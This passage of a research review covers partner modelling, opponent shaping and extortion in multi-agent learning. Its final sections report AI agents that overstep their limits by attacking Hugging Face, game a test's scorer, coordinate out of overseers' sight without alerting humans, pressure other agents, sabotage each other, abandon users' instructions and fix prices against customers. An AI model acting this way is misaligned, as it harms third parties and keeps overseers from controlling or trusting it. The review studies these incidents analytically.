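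The agents with and without influence also differed in what they saw of their partners. For the agents without influence, the researchers switched the partner's job halfway through so that the agent could observe both jobs. An agent that gives orders can compare the two at any time. This difference may explain some of the gap in the table, although it seems more natural to explain the gap by how influence affects the value of the information.

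The researchers trained each kind of agent five times in each kitchen and kept the one that earned the most reward. This is a reasonable way to study competent agents, but it does not show how often training produces an agent that models its partner.

### Cooking blind

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could not see their partner. Each agent received only its own position, the direction it was facing and what it was holding. Its partner's job was always to prepare ingredients, but the partner acted at random some of the time. The six test partners were either very reliable, with at most 10% random actions, or very unreliable, with at least 90%.

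Blind agents that had trained with varied partners made an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for blind agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without a memory. From these results, the researchers conclude that the blind agents developed internal models of their partners. The results show that memory and varied experience help, but a simpler habit might be enough to produce them. An agent could go to the pot, try to collect soup, and fetch an onion if there was none. It would then do more of the work with a bad partner without storing anything about the partner that it could use elsewhere.

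### What another agent can see

In food competition experiments, a low-ranking chimpanzee got more food when a barrier hid some of it from a dominant one. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) built a simplified version on a grid in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The learning agent gained 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant animal could not see, lost 1,000 for eating food in its view, and lost 0.1 for every step. The dominant animal could see everything in the half of the grid in front of it. To decide correctly, the agent had to combine the dominant animal's position and orientation with the food's position.

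The best agents ate the food in 93% of the cases where it was safe and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it was not. They saw the world from their own position and moved relative to the direction they were facing. Agents that saw a fixed map and moved by compass directions ate the safe food in only 78% of cases. Yet networks that only had to judge whether the dominant animal could see the food learned much faster from the map. The map seems to make it easier to work out what the other animal can see, but harder for the agent to work out its own route.

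In three of the four kinds of agent, linear probes could decode whether the dominant animal saw the food. Accuracy rose through the layers of the network, peaked around the memory and fell slightly near the output, so the networks computed this information rather than just receiving it as input.

But the dominant animal in this experiment never acted, and its only effect was to change the value of the food. A lamp that made food poisonous wherever its beam fell would have posed the same problem. Labash and colleagues claim only "level 0" perspective taking, because their agents needed thousands of episodes of the same task, whereas children and chimpanzees pass simple tests of what another can see without being trained on them.

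### A network built to model others

The agents discussed so far had to learn a task and could develop a model of others along the way. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network only to model other agents. One part of the network summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes on a small grid, a second summarises the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next move and which object it will finally take.

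The network predicted the behavior of new agents well. In one test, it trained on 120 agents and was then tested on 120 others. Some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The network separated these types without any labels. It also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, those that followed walls on the left and those that followed them on the right.

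The best-known experiment tests for false beliefs. An agent sees its favourite object but must visit another location before returning to it. While it is there, the objects sometimes change places. The agent still returns to the old spot if the change happened out of its view, but not if it saw the change. A second network, trained to predict the agent's behaviour, observes the whole scene, so it can predict correctly only if it separates what it observes from what the agent could have seen. Its predictions followed the right pattern, though it overestimated how much distant changes affected the agent's behaviour.

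Surprisingly, the network did this even when no objects had ever changed places during its training. It could have learned a simple rule from ordinary episodes, that distant objects have little effect on what a short-sighted agent does next. But a single rule about distance is a less convincing explanation for the results of another test, in which the agents had different ranges of vision and the network had to infer each agent's range from its past behaviour. This is probably the best evidence from these early studies that a network can learn to handle false beliefs without a built-in theory of them.

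Rabinowitz and colleagues studied a favourable case, in which the network had a full view of the world and was trained directly on the accuracy of its predictions. It did not have to act, so it did not need to learn when observing another agent was useful. More recent systems also act, but their predictions are still trained directly. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, a network learns to recognise a partner's intentions in Overcooked from correct labels, such as "intention to pick up an onion".

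### Changing the internal state

A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so researchers also have to change that information and see whether the agent acts differently.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a good model for such a test, though it involves only a single agent, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers first used probes to find the agent's plans in its network, then used the probes' weights to write in a different plan. When they did this in the last layer, the agent followed the new plan for its own route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% with random weights. For plans about a box's route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The control with random weights is essential because almost any disturbance of a network changes what the agent does.

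In the kitchen, this test would mean writing "slow at serving" into the agent's memory when the partner was quick, and seeing whether the agent took the partner off serving. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not do this. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) comes closer. Its agents' networks had to express named facts about a teammate before choosing an action. Altering these facts one by one showed that coordination depended mainly on which way the teammate was facing. In new agents trained without that fact, it depended mainly on whether the teammate was holding soup. These agents used information about each other that they could see at that moment, rather than lasting traits.

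Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, intervened on agents that had learned to chase. A chaser earned rewards for bumping into another agent, the explorer, and for keeping it in view, and both agents earned rewards for visiting new tiles. Each had its own network with 256 memory units. After training, the researchers could tell from an agent's memory whether the other agent was approaching or escaping. Chasers whose memory reflected the explorer's behaviour more strongly caught it more often.

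The researchers then looked for patterns of activity that the two agents shared, using a method they had also applied to pairs of mice. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two memories, the method looks for directions $u$ and $v$, both of length 1, that make

$$\mathrm{cov}(u\cdot h_1,\; v\cdot h_2)$$

as large as possible, so that the activity along one rises and falls with the activity along the other. It then finds further directions at right angles to these. Zhang and colleagues removed the ten strongest from the chaser's memory before it chose each action:

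$$h_1' = h_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{10}(u_i\cdot h_1)\,u_i.$$

The chaser then bumped into the explorer less often, kept it in view less and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of activity at random had no significant effect. Of these studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that agents trained only for reward depend on internal activity related to a partner. But the shared directions also reflect the chaser's own behaviour, so removing activity along them may have damaged its ability to chase as well as whatever information about the explorer it was using to get in the explorer's way.

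Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, found units in their network that respond to a partner's location, much like certain cells in the brains of mammals. Disabling 20 units that responded to the distance between the agents worsened the network's predictions of that distance more than disabling random units did. However, the researchers had trained the network to predict the partner, so the experiment shows how a network might store such information but not whether an agent would learn it without being trained to.

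Interventions can also mislead. If a network stores a partner's speed in two places, changing either one alone might do nothing. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines this kind of problem in language models, where researchers often replace the activity of one component at a time. In 171 of 185 runs, changing two components at once made the predicted interaction between them more than ten times as visible.

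Information that an agent uses may still be less specific to beliefs than it looks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that two small language models represented the beliefs of story characters, with evidence that the models' answers depended on these representations. But Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, traced success on such stories partly to components that detect any mismatch between a representation and the present state of the world. An out-of-date photograph creates the same kind of mismatch without involving anyone's beliefs. Showing that a network represents beliefs as such therefore requires control cases like the photograph as well as interventions.

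Another approach is to give an agent the information directly. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play a two-choice version of hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could calculate exactly. Extra training on good moves raised one small model's score as seeker from −13.5 to 2.3 per match against one of these programs. Yet a version of the model with similar training predicted its opponents' moves less accurately than a constant guess of 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was much better at using a model of its opponent than at forming one. It chose the best move in 67% of test cases on its own and in 96% when the researchers told it what the opponent believed.

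### Rewards that are not tasks

The agents in the kitchen were rewarded for making soup, and knowing the partner's speeds helped them make more of it. An intrinsic objective might not make that knowledge useful. If an agent seeks new views of the kitchen, a slow partner may be as interesting as a fast one, and the agent has no obvious reason to learn which job suits the partner.

Zhang and colleagues' control experiment comes closest to a direct test. They trained other pairs with a reward only for visiting new tiles, much like a novelty reward based only on the agent's own position. These agents explored more and more but did not seek each other out, and the researchers could not read the partner's behaviour from their memories. During training, the memories of agents in the chaser's role came to reflect the partner's behaviour less. Limited vision alone does not explain this, because pairs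 trained this way still had almost no shared activity when the researchers gave them a view of the whole arena.

This is what one would expect if agents learn only about the features of a partner that affect their reward. An agent gains little by remembering a partner that neither hides nor reveals new tiles. The partner would matter more under a broader novelty reward, or under an empowerment reward in a world where the partner can open doors. An agent that could direct its partner would also gain more from knowing what the partner can do. One could test this by keeping Mon-Williams and colleagues' three kinds of training and replacing the reward for soup with an intrinsic one.

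## Experiments on whether modelling co-players produces cooperation

In the kitchen experiments, a good model of the partner could only help, because both cooks had the same goal. Agents with conflicting interests may instead use such a model against each other. Researchers usually study this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players face the same social dilemma repeatedly and each sees what the other did in the previous round.

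### Why independent learners defect

The table shows the agent's points in one round, with the payoffs from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026).

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so defecting earns more in a single round. Players who know how many rounds there will be also do best to defect. A defection in the last round can't be punished later, so both players defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that cooperation becomes possible when the players can't anticipate how long the game will last. One simple strategy that sustains it is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first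 and then copies the partner's last move. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 1 point per round, while one that always defects earns 2 points in the first round and nothing afterwards.

Learning agents seldom discover this by themselves. A naive learner treats its partner's current policy as fixed and adjusts its own policy to earn more. Early in training, the partner's moves are close to random and on average don't depend on what the agent did before, so defecting gains a point and costs nothing later. Both learners therefore defect more and more. Once both always defect, either would lose a point by cooperating alone. In 50 runs by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 points per round. (The original payoffs are all 2 points lower. Adding 2 puts the scores on the scale of the table.)

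### Anticipating how a partner will learn

Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, drops the assumption that the partner stays the same. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the two agents' policies and $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the points each can expect. A naive learner changes $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A LOLA agent changes it to raise

$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

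where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the partner's next learning step and $\eta$ is its size. The partner's step depends on $\theta_1$, so the agent can choose a policy that steers what the partner learns. If it cooperates only after the partner has cooperated, for example, the partner's next step will be towards cooperation, which earns the agent points. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 points per round, and their behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. Foerster and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent each get a point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's networks and about 60% when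 they had to estimate the partner's network from its behaviour, so a more accurate model of the partner went with more cooperation.

The programmers built this model into the learning rule, so LOLA can't show that one would emerge. The rule also assumes the partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

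This assumption can lead to heavy losses when it is false. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested LOLA in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. A LOLA agent tends to go straight to teach its partner to swerve. This works against a naive learner, and the LOLA agent averages 0.94 points. But two LOLA agents, each wrongly assuming that the other was a naive learner, averaged −85.96 points each, whereas two naive learners, which took no account of each other's learning, averaged about zero.

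### Extortion

A player can also use its influence to take an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some simple strategies, now called extortion strategies, tie the two players' scores together on terms that favour the extortioner.

For example, suppose an extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7 when its partner cooperated in the last round, and always defects when the partner defected. If the partner cooperates in a fraction $q$ of the rounds, the long-run averages are

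$$\text{extortioner: } 2q-\tfrac{5}{7}q=\tfrac{9}{7}q,\qquad \text{partner: } 2\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}q-q=\tfrac{3}{7}q.$$

The extortioner always earns three times as much as its partner. A partner that never cooperates gets nothing. If the partner always cooperates, it gets 0.43 points per round and the extortioner gets 1.29, more than the extortioner would earn from mutual cooperation. A partner that learns only to increase its own score will therefore learn to cooperate fully, even though the split is unfair.

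Press and Dyson add that the victim of extortion can do better if it has a theory of mind about its opponent. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. A victim that knows the extortioner wants points too can withhold cooperation until the terms improve, so modelling the other player can help the victim as well as the extortioner.

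People sometimes resist extortion. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues in which people cooperated half as often with an extortionate strategy as with a generous one, so the generous strategy scored higher. The 2015 paper concludes the opposite, and suggests that the people in the earlier experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn.

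Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, learned extortion by trial and error. It treats each complete game as a single move in a longer game, during which the partner keeps learning. It learns from experience which policy to adopt next, given both players' current policies, without calculating the partner's learning step. The table shows average points per round, again with 2 added to the original scores.

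| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | Naive | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

LOLA takes the larger share when it plays a naive learner, but the naive learner still does much better than it would with another naive learner. M-FOS leaves a naive learner slightly worse off than if that learner had always defected, because the learner adjusts too slowly to keep up with changes in M-FOS's policy. Two M-FOS agents cooperate almost perfectly, but only after a training schedule in which they first play naive learners and then meet each other increasingly often.

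### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Two agents trained to exploit others can end up cooperating if both keep learning. If two copies of the extortioner in the example never changed, each would return the other's cooperation only five times in seven. Cooperation would soon die out, and neither would ever restart it. But when both keep learning, each can gain by returning cooperation more often, because the other rewards it for doing so. As both probabilities rise from 5/7 towards 1, the two strategies approach tit-for-tat.

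*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern both in exact calculations and in trained networks. Its learning-aware agents, which remember many games in a row and can therefore see a partner learn, extorted naive learners. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they became cooperative. In a group that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, agents cooperated even if they had started out always defecting, but a group of only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. Without naive learners, an agent cannot watch anyone learn, so it never finds out that its own behaviour can make others more cooperative.

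The same researchers varied how many of the partner's learning steps LOLA anticipates. With a few steps, two LOLA agents cooperated. With many, they tried to extort each other and both earned little. The longer forecast reduced cooperation, but it was not necessarily more accurate, because it still assumed a naive partner, and that assumption causes larger errors the further ahead the agent looks.

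### Learning about the partner within a game

All these methods require designers to give an agent a special way to account for another agent's learning. Weis, Meulemans and colleagues asked whether ordinary training with varied partners would be enough. Their agents play games of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy has five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents are not told which kind of partner they have.

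An agent's network stays the same during a game, but its memory lets it adjust its play to what the partner has done so far, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the network itself, much more slowly. Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One is a standard method that rewards successful actions without explicitly predicting what the partner will do. In the other, the network learns to predict the next moves and rewards, and the agent compares its options by simulating 15 rounds ahead.

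With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs. The researchers then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out within a game what kind of strategy it was facing and to adopt the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting the way it adapted.
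3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other into more cooperation during a game, and training then reinforced the change.

The results of the second and third steps were more mixed than this summary suggests. With the standard method, the extortioner earned about 1.25 points per round. With the predictive method it earned only about 0.9, which was more than its partner earned but less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Some pairs of extortioners trained with the standard method moved towards cooperation but later returned to mutual defection.

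Two changes to the main experiment each led to defection. In the first, the agents trained only against each other, without the fixed strategies. For the predictive agents, the researchers also changed the data used before the main training, so the partners were not the only difference. In the second, the researchers kept the varied partners but told the agent at the start of each game whom it was facing. They identified a fixed strategy by its five probabilities and a learning agent by a label.

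The second result is more surprising because these agents knew more about their partners but cooperated less. In the original experiment, agents had to adjust to how their partners behaved, which supported cooperation but also left them open to extortion. An agent with an accurate description of its partner can tell when it is facing another learner and keep a separate policy for those games. It no longer has to adjust to the partner's behaviour, so the partner can't influence it by rewarding cooperation.

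The agents in Weis and colleagues' experiment learned to defect against most fixed partners that didn't reciprocate, so the training did not simply teach them to cooperate. A simpler kind of fixed partner would react only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability $p$ after cooperation and $r$ after defection. Against this partner, always cooperating earns $2p-1$ per round and always defecting earns $2r$, so cooperating earns more only if $p-r>\tfrac12$. If both probabilities are random, this is true of one partner in eight. A partner that always cooperates would be easy to exploit, which is worrying if the partner is a trusting person.

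Both changes that led to defection might also have another explanation. An agent that can't distinguish learners from fixed reciprocators may cooperate with learners because some of them look like reciprocators. Adding labels or removing the fixed strategies would eliminate this reason to cooperate. The three-step analysis shows that mutual extortion can lead to cooperation, but not how much of the cooperation in the main experiment arose that way.

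Another concern is that every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, which in theory makes mutual defection the only equilibrium. Weis and colleagues say that with small networks, 100 rounds is enough to approximate an endless game. More capable agents might learn to defect near the end, and then progressively earlier.

### Other tests and larger games

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, provide independent evidence of a similar pattern, though they did not test Weis and colleagues' method. They trained a rule for updating an agent's policy between matches of 20 rounds, using only the agent's own experience. By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner facing this agent cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in only 16.4%. When they replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy from the start, the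 naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The agent's advantage therefore came from how it changed its policy over time, not from the final policy alone.

Two copies of Lee and colleagues' agent cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end, and agents from separate training runs also cooperated with each other. The researchers partly built this cooperation in, so it did not come from self-interest alone. When copies met during training, the program credited each with the average of their two scores, which gave them a direct reason to help each other.

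Their comparison also shows that the same learning method can produce almost no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, depending on an agent's earlier partners. They scaled each method's score against a copy of itself so that the best entrant in their tournament gets 1 and the worst gets 0. M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners scored 0.005. Those gradually introduced to other M-FOS agents during training scored 1.028, slightly above the best entrant.

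Results in this field are not always reliable. Lee and colleagues left two published methods, Advantage Alignment and LOQA, out of their tournament because they failed reproduction tests. In the Coin Game, their own agent did no shaping and learned much like an ordinary agent. When Meulemans and colleagues used M-FOS's training rule with a more complex network that had a long memory, the whole group defected.

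There is less evidence from larger games. Meulemans and colleagues tested a two-player version of Clean Up in which an agent can "zap" the other, freezing it for a while. Their learning-aware agents got naive partners to do most of the cleaning, yet those partners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. When learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group, they shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less. The pattern of exploiting naive partners and cooperating with each other therefore extends to at least one game more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma.

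With more than two players, an agent has less influence over each of the others. If one of ten players stops cooperating to punish a defector, the other eight suffer too, and the defector may barely notice. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* gives this limited control as one reason conflicts between individual and collective interests are hard to resolve in large groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment as suitable for more than two agents. Roughly, that method makes an agent favour actions that benefit a co-player when the agent has done well, and actions that harm the co-player when the agent has done badly. But it is one of the two methods that failed Lee and colleagues' tests. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies opponent shaping to language models.

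### If the reward is intrinsic

All the agents in these experiments earned points for a set task. With an intrinsic objective, the dilemma may disappear or take a different form. For example, an agent might play the same game but value only its empowerment over two rounds, observing both players' moves in the second. If its partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent's first move determines the partner's second, and the agent can choose its own second move freely. It can therefore bring about any of four outcomes, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. A partner that always cooperates or always defects leaves it only 1 bit, and the extortioner in the example gives it about 1.52 bits. A partner that always did the opposite of the agent's last move would also give it 2 bits. An empowerment-seeking agent would thus value a responsive partner but have no preference for mutual cooperation over mutual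 defection.

The dilemma returns if helping another agent reduces the helper's own empowerment. Suppose that holding a door open takes 1 bit of empowerment from the agent holding it and gives the other agent 2 bits. These are the payoffs of the original game, so extortion might lead to cooperation here too. An extortioner would leave its partner just enough options to make cooperating worthwhile.

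Curiosity makes the payoffs change over time. Suppose that holding a door open costs an agent 1 unit of reward and lets the other agent into a room whose novelty is worth $2/N$ on visit $N$. If both agents help each time, each gains 1 unit on the first visit, nothing on the second, and loses a third of a unit on the third. Only the first round of cooperation is worthwhile, so neither agent gives up any future benefit by defecting. An open-ended world with new rooms to discover could keep cooperation worthwhile. Agents rewarded for learning progress would also lose interest in a reliable partner.

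Curiosity might also help supply the varied partners that Weis and colleagues' agents needed, if it led agents to seek out unfamiliar co-players. But a world with more freedom also gives agents more ways to avoid dealing with co-players. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can't leave, trap its partner or switch it off, so it can get more from its partner only by influencing the partner's choices. In a richer world, an agent that keeps its options open could jam the other's switch instead.

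Cooperation may depend more on whose reward an agent maximises than on how well it models its partner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that M-FOS stops extorting its partners when its reward is the average of all players' scores. It then shapes every tested partner into full cooperation, using the same influence over their learning that it otherwise uses to exploit them. An intrinsic objective could similarly reward an agent for the other's empowerment as well as its own, but then the designers would have supplied the concern for others.

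## Observations of language-model agents working in groups

Most of the agents described so far began training with no knowledge of other agents. An agent built on a large language model has learned from a great deal of writing about people who predict, persuade, help and deceive one another, so it starts with much of what it needs to model others. Its behaviour therefore can't show that such models emerge from a general drive, but we can still learn from it what capable agents do with this knowledge when they meet in ways nobody planned.

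### Agents that found each other

In the largest example, from July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test models on difficult cybersecurity tasks. It intended each agent to work alone on its own task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

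About 1,200 agents found a place to leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly to learn how the test was scored. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents mainly wanted help. The first message on the board asked for assistance with a task that turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. Agents often expressed great excitement when they discovered the others. An agent with an impossible task might have been just as excited to find a file of answers, so this excitement isn't necessarily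 a sign of sociability.

The agents used information about each other. One was about to reply to another agent by mailbox, noticed that the other agent had not created one, and posted the reply on the main board instead. In another case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but worried about breaking the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked at how the group had handled an earlier case and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it uploaded its copy, and the owner later thanked it.

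Coordination also sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Other agents overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait.

### Help at the helper's expense

Many agents shared discoveries that did not clearly help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Several arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. One of them called this altruistic in its written reasoning.

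Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own results. Others looked for volunteers with little time left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. It gave in after another agent argued that the reluctant agent had no score left to lose and that the information would save hundreds of others. A different agent, which had first proposed one type of experiment, withdrew from its own shortly before submitting because it estimated that the experiment was more likely to spoil its result than to help.

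The volunteers often believed they were giving up little. Many had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, and thought the automatic scorer would detect this and fail them. OpenAI reports that its scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer, so some volunteers may have given up a passing result they thought they had already lost.

Self-interest was more common than altruism among the reasons for joining the attack. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several:

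| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The third motive resembles the drive to accumulate options discussed earlier, though these agents still had a set task. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

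### Cooperation that excluded people

An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none did. Some thought it was not their job. Others saw no easy way to report it and did not look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in. Some refused and left, calling it unethical. Agents could also restrain one another. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. But in an example from OpenAI, an agent that had paused over the harm it might do carried on after another agent told it to go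 ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

These agents cooperated with each other but not with the people responsible for them. OpenAI wanted to measure what each agent could do alone, but the agents pooled their work and tried to deceive the scorer. Hugging Face had no part in the test. The agents could be loyal to each other without being aligned. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

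Such agents are probably less prone to this behavior in general than the transcripts suggest. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI also chose most of the transcripts it gave the researchers by searching for agents that had used the board, so the researchers had little basis for comparing these agents with the many that never found it.

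### Why the agents helped each other

OpenAI believes the communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. It trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes rare cases in training where agents did something similar without the tool. One agent would leave a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself. Another would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and begin to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

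In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This is good evidence that the habit predated the incident. It is weaker evidence that multi-agent training caused the habit, because OpenAI does not report a comparison with a similar model that had no such training. Multi-agent training also more easily explains why an agent would seek out partners than why it would give up its own score.

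A hypothesis from an internet forum tries to explain the sacrifices. It supposes that OpenAI trained groups of agents in which every member received the group's total reward,

$$R_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the score of agent $j$. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving a task worth 1 point, so the group expects 1 point. If one agent gives up its own attempt and this raises the other four to 30%, the group expects 1.2 points. Under a shared reward, the agent that gave up is better off. If each agent kept only its own score, it would lose its 20% chance and gain nothing. The logic resembles the evolution of feeding among relatives, and an agent trained this way might go on making sacrifices in a test where nobody shares the reward.

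OpenAI has not said that it trained the model this way. It has described agents that delegate work, but an agent doing delegated work usually has no separate score to sacrifice. Other forum users replied that companies typically reward each answer on its own.

One reply suggested that obedience alone might explain the agents' behavior. If a model often works as an assistant to another agent, and its reward depends on that agent's success, it could learn to follow whatever instructions it finds in its surroundings without valuing the group. Several features of the incident fit this explanation. A single coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it. One volunteer reasoned that it should obey the collective. But some agents began risky experiments on their own, and the agent that withdrew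 had weighed the drawbacks instead of following the group.

Anderson also thinks that training agents to work under others may have made them deferential, but notes that Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission, in a less serious incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, probably trains its agents to work under others too, so both incidents could have the same cause.

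The agents' similarity may also have mattered. Copies of a model in the same situation tend to reason alike, so if one decides to help, many others will too. An agent might even count on its copies making the same choice. Similarity would explain why the behaviour spread so widely, but not why the copies chose to help rather than compete.

These explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions about when an agent will help at its own expense:

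| Explanation | What should make a difference |
|---|---|
| Generalisation from multi-agent training | Whether the model had such training |
| Shared reward in training | How much the group gains compared with what the agent loses |
| Obedience | Whether another agent gives an instruction, and how firmly |
| Similarity | Whether the other agents are copies |

In the incident, all these conditions tended to occur together. A recruiter would give a firm instruction, stress the benefit to hundreds of others, and usually address a copy of the same model with the same training. To separate the causes, an experimenter would have to vary the conditions one at a time, because even a perfect record of the events would not be enough.

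The record was too large for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Rao describes a dispute between commentators who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation and sceptics who see an ordinary security failure. The transcripts support neither view very well. The agents did organise themselves and help each other, but nobody has shown that this came from a general social drive.

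### Copies with conflicting goals

Copies of a model do not always cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. The copies did not know about each other at first, but with every model tested, they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

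The outcome depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out or with no settlement. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation to these two models repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, repaired the damage and asked a human to resolve the conflict, which OpenAI's agents never did.

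In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide whose version of a program performed best. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own version. It used its understanding of the other agents both to settle the dispute and to gain an advantage.

The situations were too different to show whether OpenAI's training made its agents more cooperative than Anthropic's. An OpenAI agent could usually solve its task without making another's harder, whereas only one of the three Claude agents could succeed. When Claude agents had a common interest, they cooperated readily, in a pricing game at the customers' expense. Three to eight competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit, agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each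 other's prices even without one.

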